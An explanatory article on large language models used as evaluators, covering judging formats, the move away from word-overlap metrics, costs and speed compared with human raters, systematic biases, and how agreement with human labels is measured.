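# Language models as evaluators: savings over human evaluation, biases and safeguards

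## How a language model is used as a judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares or checks the outputs of other systems. The output being evaluated is called the candidate answer, and it may be an essay, a program or a whole customer-service conversation. Companies and researchers use judges mostly because human evaluators are slower and usually more expensive. But judges make mistakes, some of them systematic, and finding and fixing those mistakes also costs money. The real saving is what remains after making the verdicts good enough for the decision that depends on them, and it probably differs a lot between picking the better of two draft prompts and checking medical advice.

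### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can check many AI outputs, such as a numerical answer or a bug fix that has tests, but responses to open-ended requests need a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A simple rule could check the first letters in the rewrite, but not whether the blog post is good. People can judge that, but they are "exceptionally slow and costly" as raters.

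For two decades researchers got around this by counting words. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, compares a candidate text with a reference written by a person. It calculates the share of the candidate's single words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the candidate is too short. ROUGE is a similar family of scores for summaries. One common version finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. These scores cost almost nothing to compute, but using them means assuming that good answers have similar wording.

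In conversation, scores based on word overlap with a reference reply track human ratings poorly. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning an evening, one of whom suggests a film. The reference reply turns the film down and asks for something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. This reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for BLEU (on runs of up to four words) and 0.12 for ROUGE. On technical support chats, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. When the human raters were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on the quality of replies and the word-overlap scores failed to capture it.

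*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of the reliability of evaluation metrics, reports that LLM judges' scores correlate more closely with human ratings than older metrics do, but that the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely between methods.

### One judging call

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the call as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes one or more candidate answers C and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice. In the simplest case J is an ordinary model plus a prompt, and the prompt has to carry the question, the candidate answers, the criteria and the form that the verdict should take. Here is an invented one:

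> Below are a question and two answers. Decide which answer would be more useful to the person who asked. Put accuracy first and clarity second. Ignore the length and order of the answers. Explain your decision in two sentences, then finish with a line that reads "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".
>
> Question: Why are my tomato seedlings so tall and thin?
>
> Answer A: They need more light. Move them to a brighter window, or hang a lamp just above them.
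>
> Answer B: Great question! Tall, thin stems are a sign of vigorous growth, so you're doing everything right. Keep watering and feeding them, and enjoy your harvest!

The judge might reply: "Answer A gives the usual cause and a remedy that works. Answer B is friendly but wrongly treats a symptom of weak growth as a good sign. Verdict: A."

A short script reads the last line, stores an A and sends off the next pair. The script ignores the explanation, but it is useful when someone wants to know why a model lost. The explanation comes before the verdict because a language model produces text from left to right, so its reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. The format is strict because a script usually can't extract a verdict from a reply that breaks it. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, two of the three judges broke the required format in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases.

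They published a similar prompt for comparing two answers. In it, they tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. Their judges still often changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped, so forbidding a bias in the prompt does not eliminate it.

### Comparing, scoring and ticking off criteria

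The tomato prompt is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two candidate answers and names the better one or declares a tie. This format suits questions like "is the new version better than the old one?", but the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so comparing all of them on 80 questions takes 15,200 calls. Arena-Hard, an automatic ranking described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), avoids this by using one fixed baseline model. The judge compares each model's answers with the baseline's on 500 hard prompts, so adding a model takes 500 comparisons regardless of how many are already ranked. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that some tasks have no second answer to compare with, or need a finer scale than better and worse.

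In direct scoring, the judge sees one candidate answer and gives it a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 10, so twenty models on 80 questions need only 1,600 calls. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. In their data, GPT-4's scores and comparisons picked the same winner 97% of the time on first-turn questions where both named one. With ties included, they agreed 70% of the time. Scores are also hard to interpret. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses one whole number to cover helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a 6 could mean a clear answer with an error in it or a correct answer that is hard to follow.

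In rubric-based judging, the judge says yes or no to each item on a list of criteria, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a sample list for a support agent handling a refund: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the company policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks the other requirements, such as whether the refund went through and stayed under $100.

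Criteria can carry different weights. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, each criterion is worth a nonzero number of points from −10 to 10, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began and −6 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that recommends the ambulance and the dose but doesn't ask about the pain earns 8 − 6 = 2 of 12 possible points, or 0.17. A single conversation can score below zero, but the final score is the average over conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Grading each criterion with a separate request further multiplies the number of calls. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this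 when it applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, which took 41,180 requests, with a median of 12 per summary.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lays out the case for rubrics, which is that each question can have its own standard of success, and the judge never has to weigh two answers against each other or decide what a 7 is. In *JudgmentBench*, however, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rubric scores were much less accurate than pairwise comparisons. They took 30 real legal tasks, generated answers at three deliberately different levels of quality, and collected over 1,500 judgements of each type from practising attorneys. Pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores, and the pattern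 also held for LLM judges. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the 30 tasks came from one profession and answers built to differ in overall quality may favour a method that measures overall quality. Still, it shows that splitting a judgement into small questions doesn't guarantee a better one. A rubric does reliably provide a list of the criteria an answer failed, which a developer can act on.

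### With and without a reference answer

Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a solution that someone has reason to trust. Without one, the judge has to know the subject, and even that may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an arithmetic problem about buying books. It found the correct total, $280, when solving the problem on its own, but when asked to compare two wrong answers, it endorsed the one that gave $295 and, in its own working, added 100, 90 and 90 to make 295. Over 20 trials with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when shown a solution it had produced earlier in a separate call. Current models can do that arithmetic, but the example shows how the answers a judge reads can mislead it.

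In direct scoring, a reference gives the judge a fixed standard. *SurveyEval* (2025), which grades machine-written reviews of the research literature, shows the judge a human-written review of the same topic, on the grounds that scoring from a description of the criteria alone is often too lenient about rigour and evidence. A rubric of general items, such as "the explanation is clear", can work without a reference, but a rubric with items specific to the question is already a partial answer key. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were each specific to a single conversation. Somebody with medical training had to supply the knowledge behind them, so part of the human labour has moved from grading answers to writing criteria.

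### How the practice spread

In 2023, researchers using the first LLM judges asked a strong model to rate a response or pick a winner, with little further guidance. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) traces how the field moved to designed protocols and rubrics once it became clear how much the prompt's wording mattered. In March 2023, the group behind Vicuna, an early open chatbot, used GPT-4 to grade it. In June, Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Vicuna, published the first systematic study, along with two sources of human verdicts for checking judges. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply; it gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. With ties left out, GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the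 time, about as often as people matched each other, and this result did much to gain acceptance for the method.

Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. Language models did the counting, and on a sample of 110 papers they agreed with human readers about the use of judges 95% of the time. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a partly hand-checked study of longer texts, found judges in half of the papers that its annotators read. About four in five machine translation papers still report BLEU, an older automatic score.

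Leaderboards are the most visible use of language models as judges outside research papers. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranks models partly by pairwise comparisons, which it converts into Elo ratings, and partly by rubric, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On its version of a legal benchmark, a panel of three judges grades each piece of work criterion by criterion, as its *AI Model Evaluations* explains. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed much the same. Scores from before and after such a change are not quite comparable, because they depend partly on the judge.

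Companies also test their products this way. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, switched from grading its editing agent by hand to using LLM judges. Its product team sets the criteria, and people periodically check the grading. Judges are also used to monitor running services, either to screen live traffic for harmful requests and replies or to help an outsider audit the service, as with the AI Overviews.

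The last big use is training. A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) is one of several recent projects that build rubrics for this purpose. A judge's mistake does more damage in training than in a table of results, because the model being trained learns from it.

### Test sets for judges

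To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels, which are verdicts by people, or with answers known to be right. They count how often the two coincide, or compute Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce. A few test sets come up again and again:

- MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares human preferences between chatbot answers.
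- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error.
- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one across chat, reasoning and safety, and borrows some of its pairs from MT-Bench and LLMBar.
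- LLMBar, by Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often with a more polished or engaging style.

A judge that does well on one of these won't necessarily do well on the next. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench because crowd workers under time pressure are poor at spotting errors in hard problems, so a judge could match their preferences closely and still accept a faulty proof.

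### Noise and bias

The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they cancel out when scores are averaged, not just on how many there are. Random errors, called noise, tend to cancel. Suppose model X deserves an average score of 7.0 out of 10 and model Y deserves 7.2, and a judge scores every answer one point too high or too low with equal probability. A single score is nearly useless for comparing the models, but the typical error of an average over n answers is only 1/√n of a point. That is 0.1 after 100 answers and 0.01 after 10,000, which is small enough to make Y's lead clear.

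A judge might make no random errors but always add half a point to long answers. If X writes long answers and Y writes short ones, X now averages 7.5 while Y still averages 7.2, and the wrong model wins by 0.3 whether the judge scores 100 answers or 10,000. This is bias, an error in one direction, and more verdicts only make the wrong result look more certain. If both models had written long answers, each would have gained half a point and the ranking would have been correct, but both would have wrongly cleared a pass mark of 7.3. Bias therefore distorts a ranking when it affects the candidates unequally.

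The three best-documented biases can each skew many verdicts in the same direction: position bias (a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt), verbosity bias (a preference for length beyond what the content justifies) and self-preference (a judge's tendency to overrate its own model's answers). Machine verdicts are cheap, so averaging out random noise is too. Detecting a bias adds to the cost because it takes human labels or a controlled test, such as showing the judge the same pair of answers in both orders.

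## What machine judging costs and how fast it is

Comparisons between judges and human raters usually quote one figure, the price of a single verdict. It is a poor guide to what an evaluation will cost, so it helps to keep four quantities apart:

- The price per verdict is the cost of one machine verdict or one human label.
- The price per usable verdict is the total spending divided by the number of verdicts left after throwing out careless or unreadable ones.
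- The time to a result runs from the decision to evaluate until the last verdict arrives.
- The price per trustworthy conclusion includes everything someone has to buy before acting on the result, such as human labels to check the judge.

### What people and models cost for the same labelling job

Much of the evidence comparing people and models comes from labelling, in which they sort texts into categories. A judge typically has more to read than a labeller, but labelling studies are still useful because the people and the model do much the same job.

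Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six crowdworkers to answer two questions to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The 5,000 comments cost $416, or $0.083 each, including the recruitment platform's fee. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same questions about 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each, roughly 77 times less. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers bought the labels. They showed 1,200 of the comments to three or six people each, so an individual human label cost closer to $0.05, and they got the model at half price because OpenAI discounts work that can wait up to 24 hours. They also used more machine labels than human ones. They trained one set of classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and another on 24,774 machine labels, which cost $28, so the overall saving was about a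 factor of ten.

In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT cost about a thirtieth as much as crowdworkers, but the model and prices in that comparison are now outdated.

The saving can also be small. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers mark what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. Three people labelled each sentence, for a total of about £0.41, or $0.55 at the exchange rate that Hakimi and colleagues used. The researchers also estimated what a model would cost at 10,000 tokens per sentence (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill). A self-hosted open model would cost at most $0.0025, some 220 times less than the crowd. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36, only a third less than the three crowd labels and about twice as much as one. The estimate varied by a factor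 of more than 140 depending on the model, so no single figure describes how much cheaper a model is than a person.

### Paying for verdicts that nobody can use

Human labels often cost more than their nominal price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, any person of some kind, or one specific person. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 comments, but Hartmann had to pay all 41 workers and kept the labels of only 18, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, so they appear to be the cheaper option.

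That comparison is less solid than it seems, because the price per usable verdict depends heavily on what the buyer counts as usable. Hartmann dropped everyone who did worse than chance on the comments that served as attention checks, then kept only the better half of the rest. A rule like that will roughly double the price of any group, however careful its members are. It also kept only two of the seven students, and the $68.75 doesn't account for the other five. With nobody dropped, the crowdworkers were cheaper per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 against $85.13.

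Language models rarely fail to return a readable verdict. GPT-5.2 gave a valid reply for all 25,974 TikTok comments, while the open model Qwen3.5 reached its token limit on 136. The price per readable verdict is therefore close to the price per verdict requested, though a readable verdict can still be wrong.

### What a judge costs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that a pairwise comparison cost about $0.001 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025. Each price covers two calls, because each model judged every pair in both orders. The cheaper model agreed with human preferences about as often as the more expensive one.

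In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured newer models in September 2026. They asked for 5,003 single-criterion verdicts on student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot conversations and health advice. Three of the judges were low-priced language models. The fourth, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

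| Judge | Price per 1,000 verdicts | Time for all 5,003 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.37 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | $4.11 | 16 minutes |
| Jev (TypeSafe) | $0.013 | 29 seconds |

At these rates, the 41,180 criterion checks on Google's AI Overviews described earlier would cost about $15 with Luna and $170 with Gemini.

The cost of a model's verdicts depends on more than its list price. Gemini's tokens cost three to four times as much as Luna's, but its verdicts cost eleven times as much, largely because it produced many more reasoning tokens. A model writes these tokens as it works towards an answer, and providers bill them as output. On the test sets with graded scales, Gemini wrote about 2.6 million of them and Luna about 340,000. Using DeepSeek cost a third more than DeepSeek's own list prices implied, because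 Rao and Callison-Burch reached it through an intermediary that spread the requests over several providers.

Longer material costs more to judge. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) covers systems that look up company documents before they answer. It estimates that judging costs about $0.014 per conversation turn, or $6.60 for 469 turns, with a typical prompt of 3,000 tokens and a reply of 400.

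Measured prices are hard to find for judging long agent tasks, in which a model may work for hours and leave a huge record. A rough calculation shows why they would matter. Suppose the record of one task runs to 200,000 tokens and the judge is GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs $2 per million input tokens, more than Luna. Reading the record once costs $0.40. Checking ten criteria in ten separate requests costs $4 for input alone, and at that price a human reader may not be much more expensive. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for text that its servers have recently stored, which could bring the $4 down to around a dollar. Such discounts don't always apply, though, and Gemini's bills in the September tests showed no stored input.

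Expert prices also vary widely. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists and some tasks that take several hours, so a single difficult case could cost over $1,000, which is close to the top of the range. Ordinary professional grading presumably costs far less, though still hundreds of times more than a machine verdict.

### What raises the bill

Most safeguards against a judge's errors involve asking for more verdicts, so their cost is fairly predictable. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and therefore the cost. Asking one judge three times triples the cost, as does using a panel of three equally priced judges. If the judges' prices differ, the increase depends on which judge the panel is compared with. The three language models in the table above would together cost 1.3 times as much as Gemini alone, but 14 times as much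 as Luna alone.

Asking a judge to score the same answer several times can cost less than the number of scores suggests. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, requested eight scores for each answer in a single call to GPT-5.4. This cost five times as much as one score, not eight, because OpenAI charges for the prompt only once per call. Output therefore made up 57% of the price of one score. If its share is s, eight scores cost 1 + 7s times as much as one, and 1 + 7s = 5 gives s = 4/7. The share was similar in Gemini's September bill, at 60%. Eight scores from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini cost only 1.2 times as much as one from the full model.

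Because output is such a large part of the bill, extra reasoning can be expensive. Hakimi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 on their own hardware with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised computing time from 2.5 to 26 GPU-hours, but agreement with the human labels only from 78.9% to 80.3%. The task was simple labelling, and harder judgements may well benefit more.

| Change | Effect on the machine bill | Measured or set out by |
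|---|---|---|
| Both orders instead of one | 2 times | Soumik |
| Three calls and a majority vote | 3 times | Soumik |
| Eight scores in one call | 5 times | Lail and Markham |
| One criterion per call instead of the whole rubric | 1.2 to 1.8 times | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| High reasoning effort instead of the default | 1.2 to 2.1 times | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| The same company's higher-tier model | 1 to 8 times | Rao and Callison-Burch |

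These factors multiply, so three equally priced judges, each run on both orders at a reasoning effort that doubles the price, cost 12 times as much as one plain call.

Users can also reduce the cost by choosing a cheaper judge after checking that it does the job. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, uses the small model o4-mini because it agreed with experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did and cost less. Another option is a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades with Jev as the first judge. On seven of nine test sets, the cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its price. It did so on only four of the nine when the language models read whole rubrics at once, since that had already made them cheaper.

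### How long a result takes

The September tests took 14 to 105 minutes, depending partly on how many requests ran at once and how quickly the providers served them. Even the slowest judge averaged nearly 50 verdicts a minute. Hartmann's human participants needed one to two hours per 100 comments, and a person can keep that up for only about eight hours a day.

For simple tasks, though, people can be faster than this suggests. The six crowdworkers in the TikTok study each worked for about four hours and twenty minutes in total, so they could have finished in an afternoon if they had worked at the same time. At the discounted price for GPT-5.2, OpenAI could take up to 24 hours. Donhauser and colleagues had their crowd labels within two days, but the student labels took several weeks.

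Human evaluation takes longer when the raters have to be experts, and in these cases the advantage of a model judge is mostly that it is available. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) identifies the logistics of recruiting physicians as an obstacle to large human evaluations.

When a judge screens live traffic, the time that matters is how long a single verdict takes. Jev typically replied in about 0.2 seconds. A language model that writes out its reasoning first generally takes longer, which limits how much checking a service can do before its users notice the delay.

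### From 10,000 verdicts to one conclusion

Suppose a company wants 10,000 pairwise comparisons between its old and new medical assistants, and experts charge $5 for each. That $5 would pay for three minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, or 36 seconds of an oncologist's at $500 an hour.

Experts alone would cost $50,000. A judge at $0.015 per comparison, with both orders included, would cost $150, which is 333 times less. Before relying on the judge, the company asks experts to label 500 of the pairs. That adds $2,500 and brings the total to $2,650, about 19 times less than experts alone.

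In general, if N is the number of comparisons, m the number of human labels, h the price of an expert label and j the price of a machine verdict, then

saving = Nh / (Nj + mh) = 1 / (j/h + m/N).

In the example, j/h is 0.003 and m/N is 0.05, so nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the human labels, and a company that is already paying experts has little reason to economise on the judge. A free judge would raise the saving only to 20-fold. Switching to the judge that costs $0.001 would save $140, the price of 28 expert labels, and using a panel of three judges at $0.015 each would add $300.

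The saving also depends on the size of the job, because the number of labels needed to check a judge doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of verdicts:

| Comparisons | Experts only | Judge plus 500 expert labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,515 | 2-fold |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $2,650 | 19-fold |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $4,000 | 125-fold |

The figure of 500 labels is also an assumption. The right number depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts', and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate it. If the company can reuse a single set of 500 labels for five rounds of 10,000 comparisons, the total cost would be $3,250, against $250,000 for experts, a 77-fold saving. If the answers or the judge change so much that every round needs new labels, the saving stays at 19-fold.

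At three minutes each, 10,000 expert comparisons take 500 working hours. A judge as fast as Luna was in September would need about half an hour, but experts would need 25 hours to label the 500 examples used to check it, so the company would wait days for a result it can trust.

The "experts only" column may overstate the judge's savings, because it assumes that the company would otherwise have bought every comparison from experts. Often it wouldn't need to. With 500 expert comparisons alone, it could estimate how often the new assistant wins to within about ±4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.044, for a 95% interval). If the new assistant wins 60% of them, it is clearly better, and the judge's verdicts add nothing to that decision. If it wins 52%, 500 labels are too few to distinguish the result from a tie, while 10,000 comparisons would narrow the margin to 1 point. A judge could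 save the company a lot of money in this second case, provided that its verdicts follow the experts' closely enough, since the margin accounts for noise but not bias.

### What the price leaves out

Besides lowering the price per verdict, machine judging makes it practical to repeat an evaluation. A developer can change a prompt in the evening and have results from a full rerun by morning. The three language models in the September tests produced about 15,000 verdicts for less than $27, so Rao and Callison-Burch could afford to repeat the exercise with whole rubrics, more reasoning and higher-tier models. Few researchers could pay people to do that. But reruns don't always give the same verdicts. When Luna judged 82 items twice, it gave the same verdict on 71. Verdicts may also change because providers can update a model without changing its name.

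Machine judging also reduces how much harmful text people have to read. Hakimi and colleagues give this as one of their motives, since sustained exposure to hostile comments carries psychological risks. They still needed crowdworkers to read 5,000 comments, 1,200 of which they used to test the classifiers.

Hartmann declines to give a price for the models on the grounds that their price is not their true cost. Hartmann argues that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss, so current prices may not last, and that these prices leave out environmental damage. Morin and Marttinen Larsson, two linguists who paid $104 in fees to label text with GPT-5, counter that a model uses far less energy and water, and emits far less carbon, than a person doing the same work. Hartmann replies that the estimates behind this claim come from a mid-sized model without reasoning, and that they count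 a share of the worker's entire environmental footprint as part of the work.

Figures like these can't easily settle the environmental dispute, but the point about subsidies is easier to test. Hakimi and colleagues calculated that running Qwen3.5 on rented chips, at $2.79 an hour per chip, would label the 25,974 comments for $73 with reasoning and $7 without. That is about $0.003 and $0.0003 per comment, still about 30 and 300 times below the human price. A rental rate should roughly cover the chips and their electricity, though not the training of the model, so subsidies probably don't explain most of the gap, at least for short texts. In the example of the medical assistants, even a tenfold rise in the judge's price would only raise the total from $2,650 to $4,000, still 12.5 times less than experts alone.

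Replacing human judges with models also loses what people notice while they work, which is harder to price. In Hartmann's study, the instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants labelled them as generic. These labels counted as errors, yet they exposed an inconsistency in the instructions, and Hartmann revised the categories for future work. The models tended to follow the instructions as written. A company that keeps 500 expert labels can keep some of this benefit only if it asks the experts for comments and someone reads them.

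## What agreement with human raters does and does not show

A company that buys 500 expert labels to check its judge will probably start by counting how often the judge and the experts give the same verdict. Suppose they match on 85% of pairs. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company counted ties, how often two experts would agree, and what it plans to do with the verdicts. An agreement rate high enough for choosing between two models may be far too low for deciding which individual answers are safe to send to patients.

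### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It overstates how well a judge performs when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose experts read 100 medical answers and find 10 of them unsafe. A judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the unsafe answers.

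Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the experts would agree if each kept its usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that calls everything safe, it is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A second judge flags 10 answers, including 6 of the 10 that the experts flagged. It agrees with the experts on those 6 and on 86 safe answers, or 92% in all. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. The two judges differ by only 2 percentage points in exact agreement but by 0.56 in kappa.

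Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of items. Suppose the better judge still catches 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 safe ones, but only 1 answer in 100 is now unsafe. Its agreement rises to 95%, while its kappa falls to 0.19. Comparing kappas from different test sets is therefore risky.

Neither measure shows whether the errors raise or lower scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the right verdicts. The judge matched 95% of them, but it accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all of its mistakes raised the score, so they were bias and not just noise.

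### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The judges dated from April 2024 to March 2026. All made pairwise comparisons with the same prompt, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the scores may understate what some models can do.

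| Test set | Items | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The JudgeBench row shows that judges have become much better at spotting errors. When Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in 2024, strong models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In the newer study, the four judges from 2024 have kappas of 0.27 to 0.33, while Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84. OpenAI's models went from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Some of this gain may come from training data, since JudgeBench has been public since 2024, but the gain is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The same three OpenAI models score 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, so their improvement does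 not show up there.

A judge's rank on one test set is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between two of the sets. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by only 0.007 in kappa on average, and a kappa from 2,391 comparisons has a sampling error of roughly 0.014. But noise can't explain Llama's fall of 15 places, because JudgeBench scores are widely spread and Llama is near the bottom. Llama's verdicts resemble people's preferences between chatbot answers, but it is bad at finding subtle errors in mathematics and code. A team choosing a judge should look for the ability its own task requires.

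### Why the agreement figure is so much higher than kappa

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement on this test set. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because MT-Bench has three verdicts (A, B or tie).

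The arithmetic doesn't support this. If chance agreement is one third, then agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77. Kappa would fall to 0.51 only if chance agreement were 0.69, far more than three evenly used verdicts could produce.

Ties probably explain the rest of the gap between exact agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues leave out every pair that the human called a tie when they calculate exact agreement, but they appear to keep those pairs for kappa. If so, the two figures describe different sets of items. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.51 implies agreement of about 67% on all the pairs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans was 85% without ties and 66% with them. Agreement of 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, which is close to what the best judges score in the newer study. The two studies don't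 treat ties identically, since Zheng and colleagues also dropped pairs that the judge called a tie, but the close match still supports this explanation. On these numbers, leaving out ties accounts for about 18 points of Gemini's gap and correcting for chance accounts for the other 16.

RewardBench provides a check, because it has no human ties. When both measures cover the same items, the gap between them equals

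chance agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one half and the gap equals the error rate. On RewardBench, the judges' average error rate is 9% and their average gap is about 10 points, so the formula works there. On MT-Bench, it predicts a gap of 8 to 11 points, about a quarter of the actual gap.

A report of "85% agreement" on MT-Bench may be accurate for pairs on which the person had a preference, even if the judge and the person gave the same verdict on only two thirds of all pairs. Switching to kappa, as Norman and colleagues recommend, is sensible, but readers also need to know how ties were handled.

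### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when given the same item again, and valid if its verdicts depend on the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge can be repeatable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilograms gives consistent readings that don't depend on weight.

High repeatability is weak evidence that a judge is right. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times on each item and scored repeatability on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. The average was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, at 0.99 and 0.98, but it also had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench and the strongest position bias of all 21. Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally repeatable on JudgeBench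 (0.90 and 0.89), but their kappas were 0.72 and 0.28.

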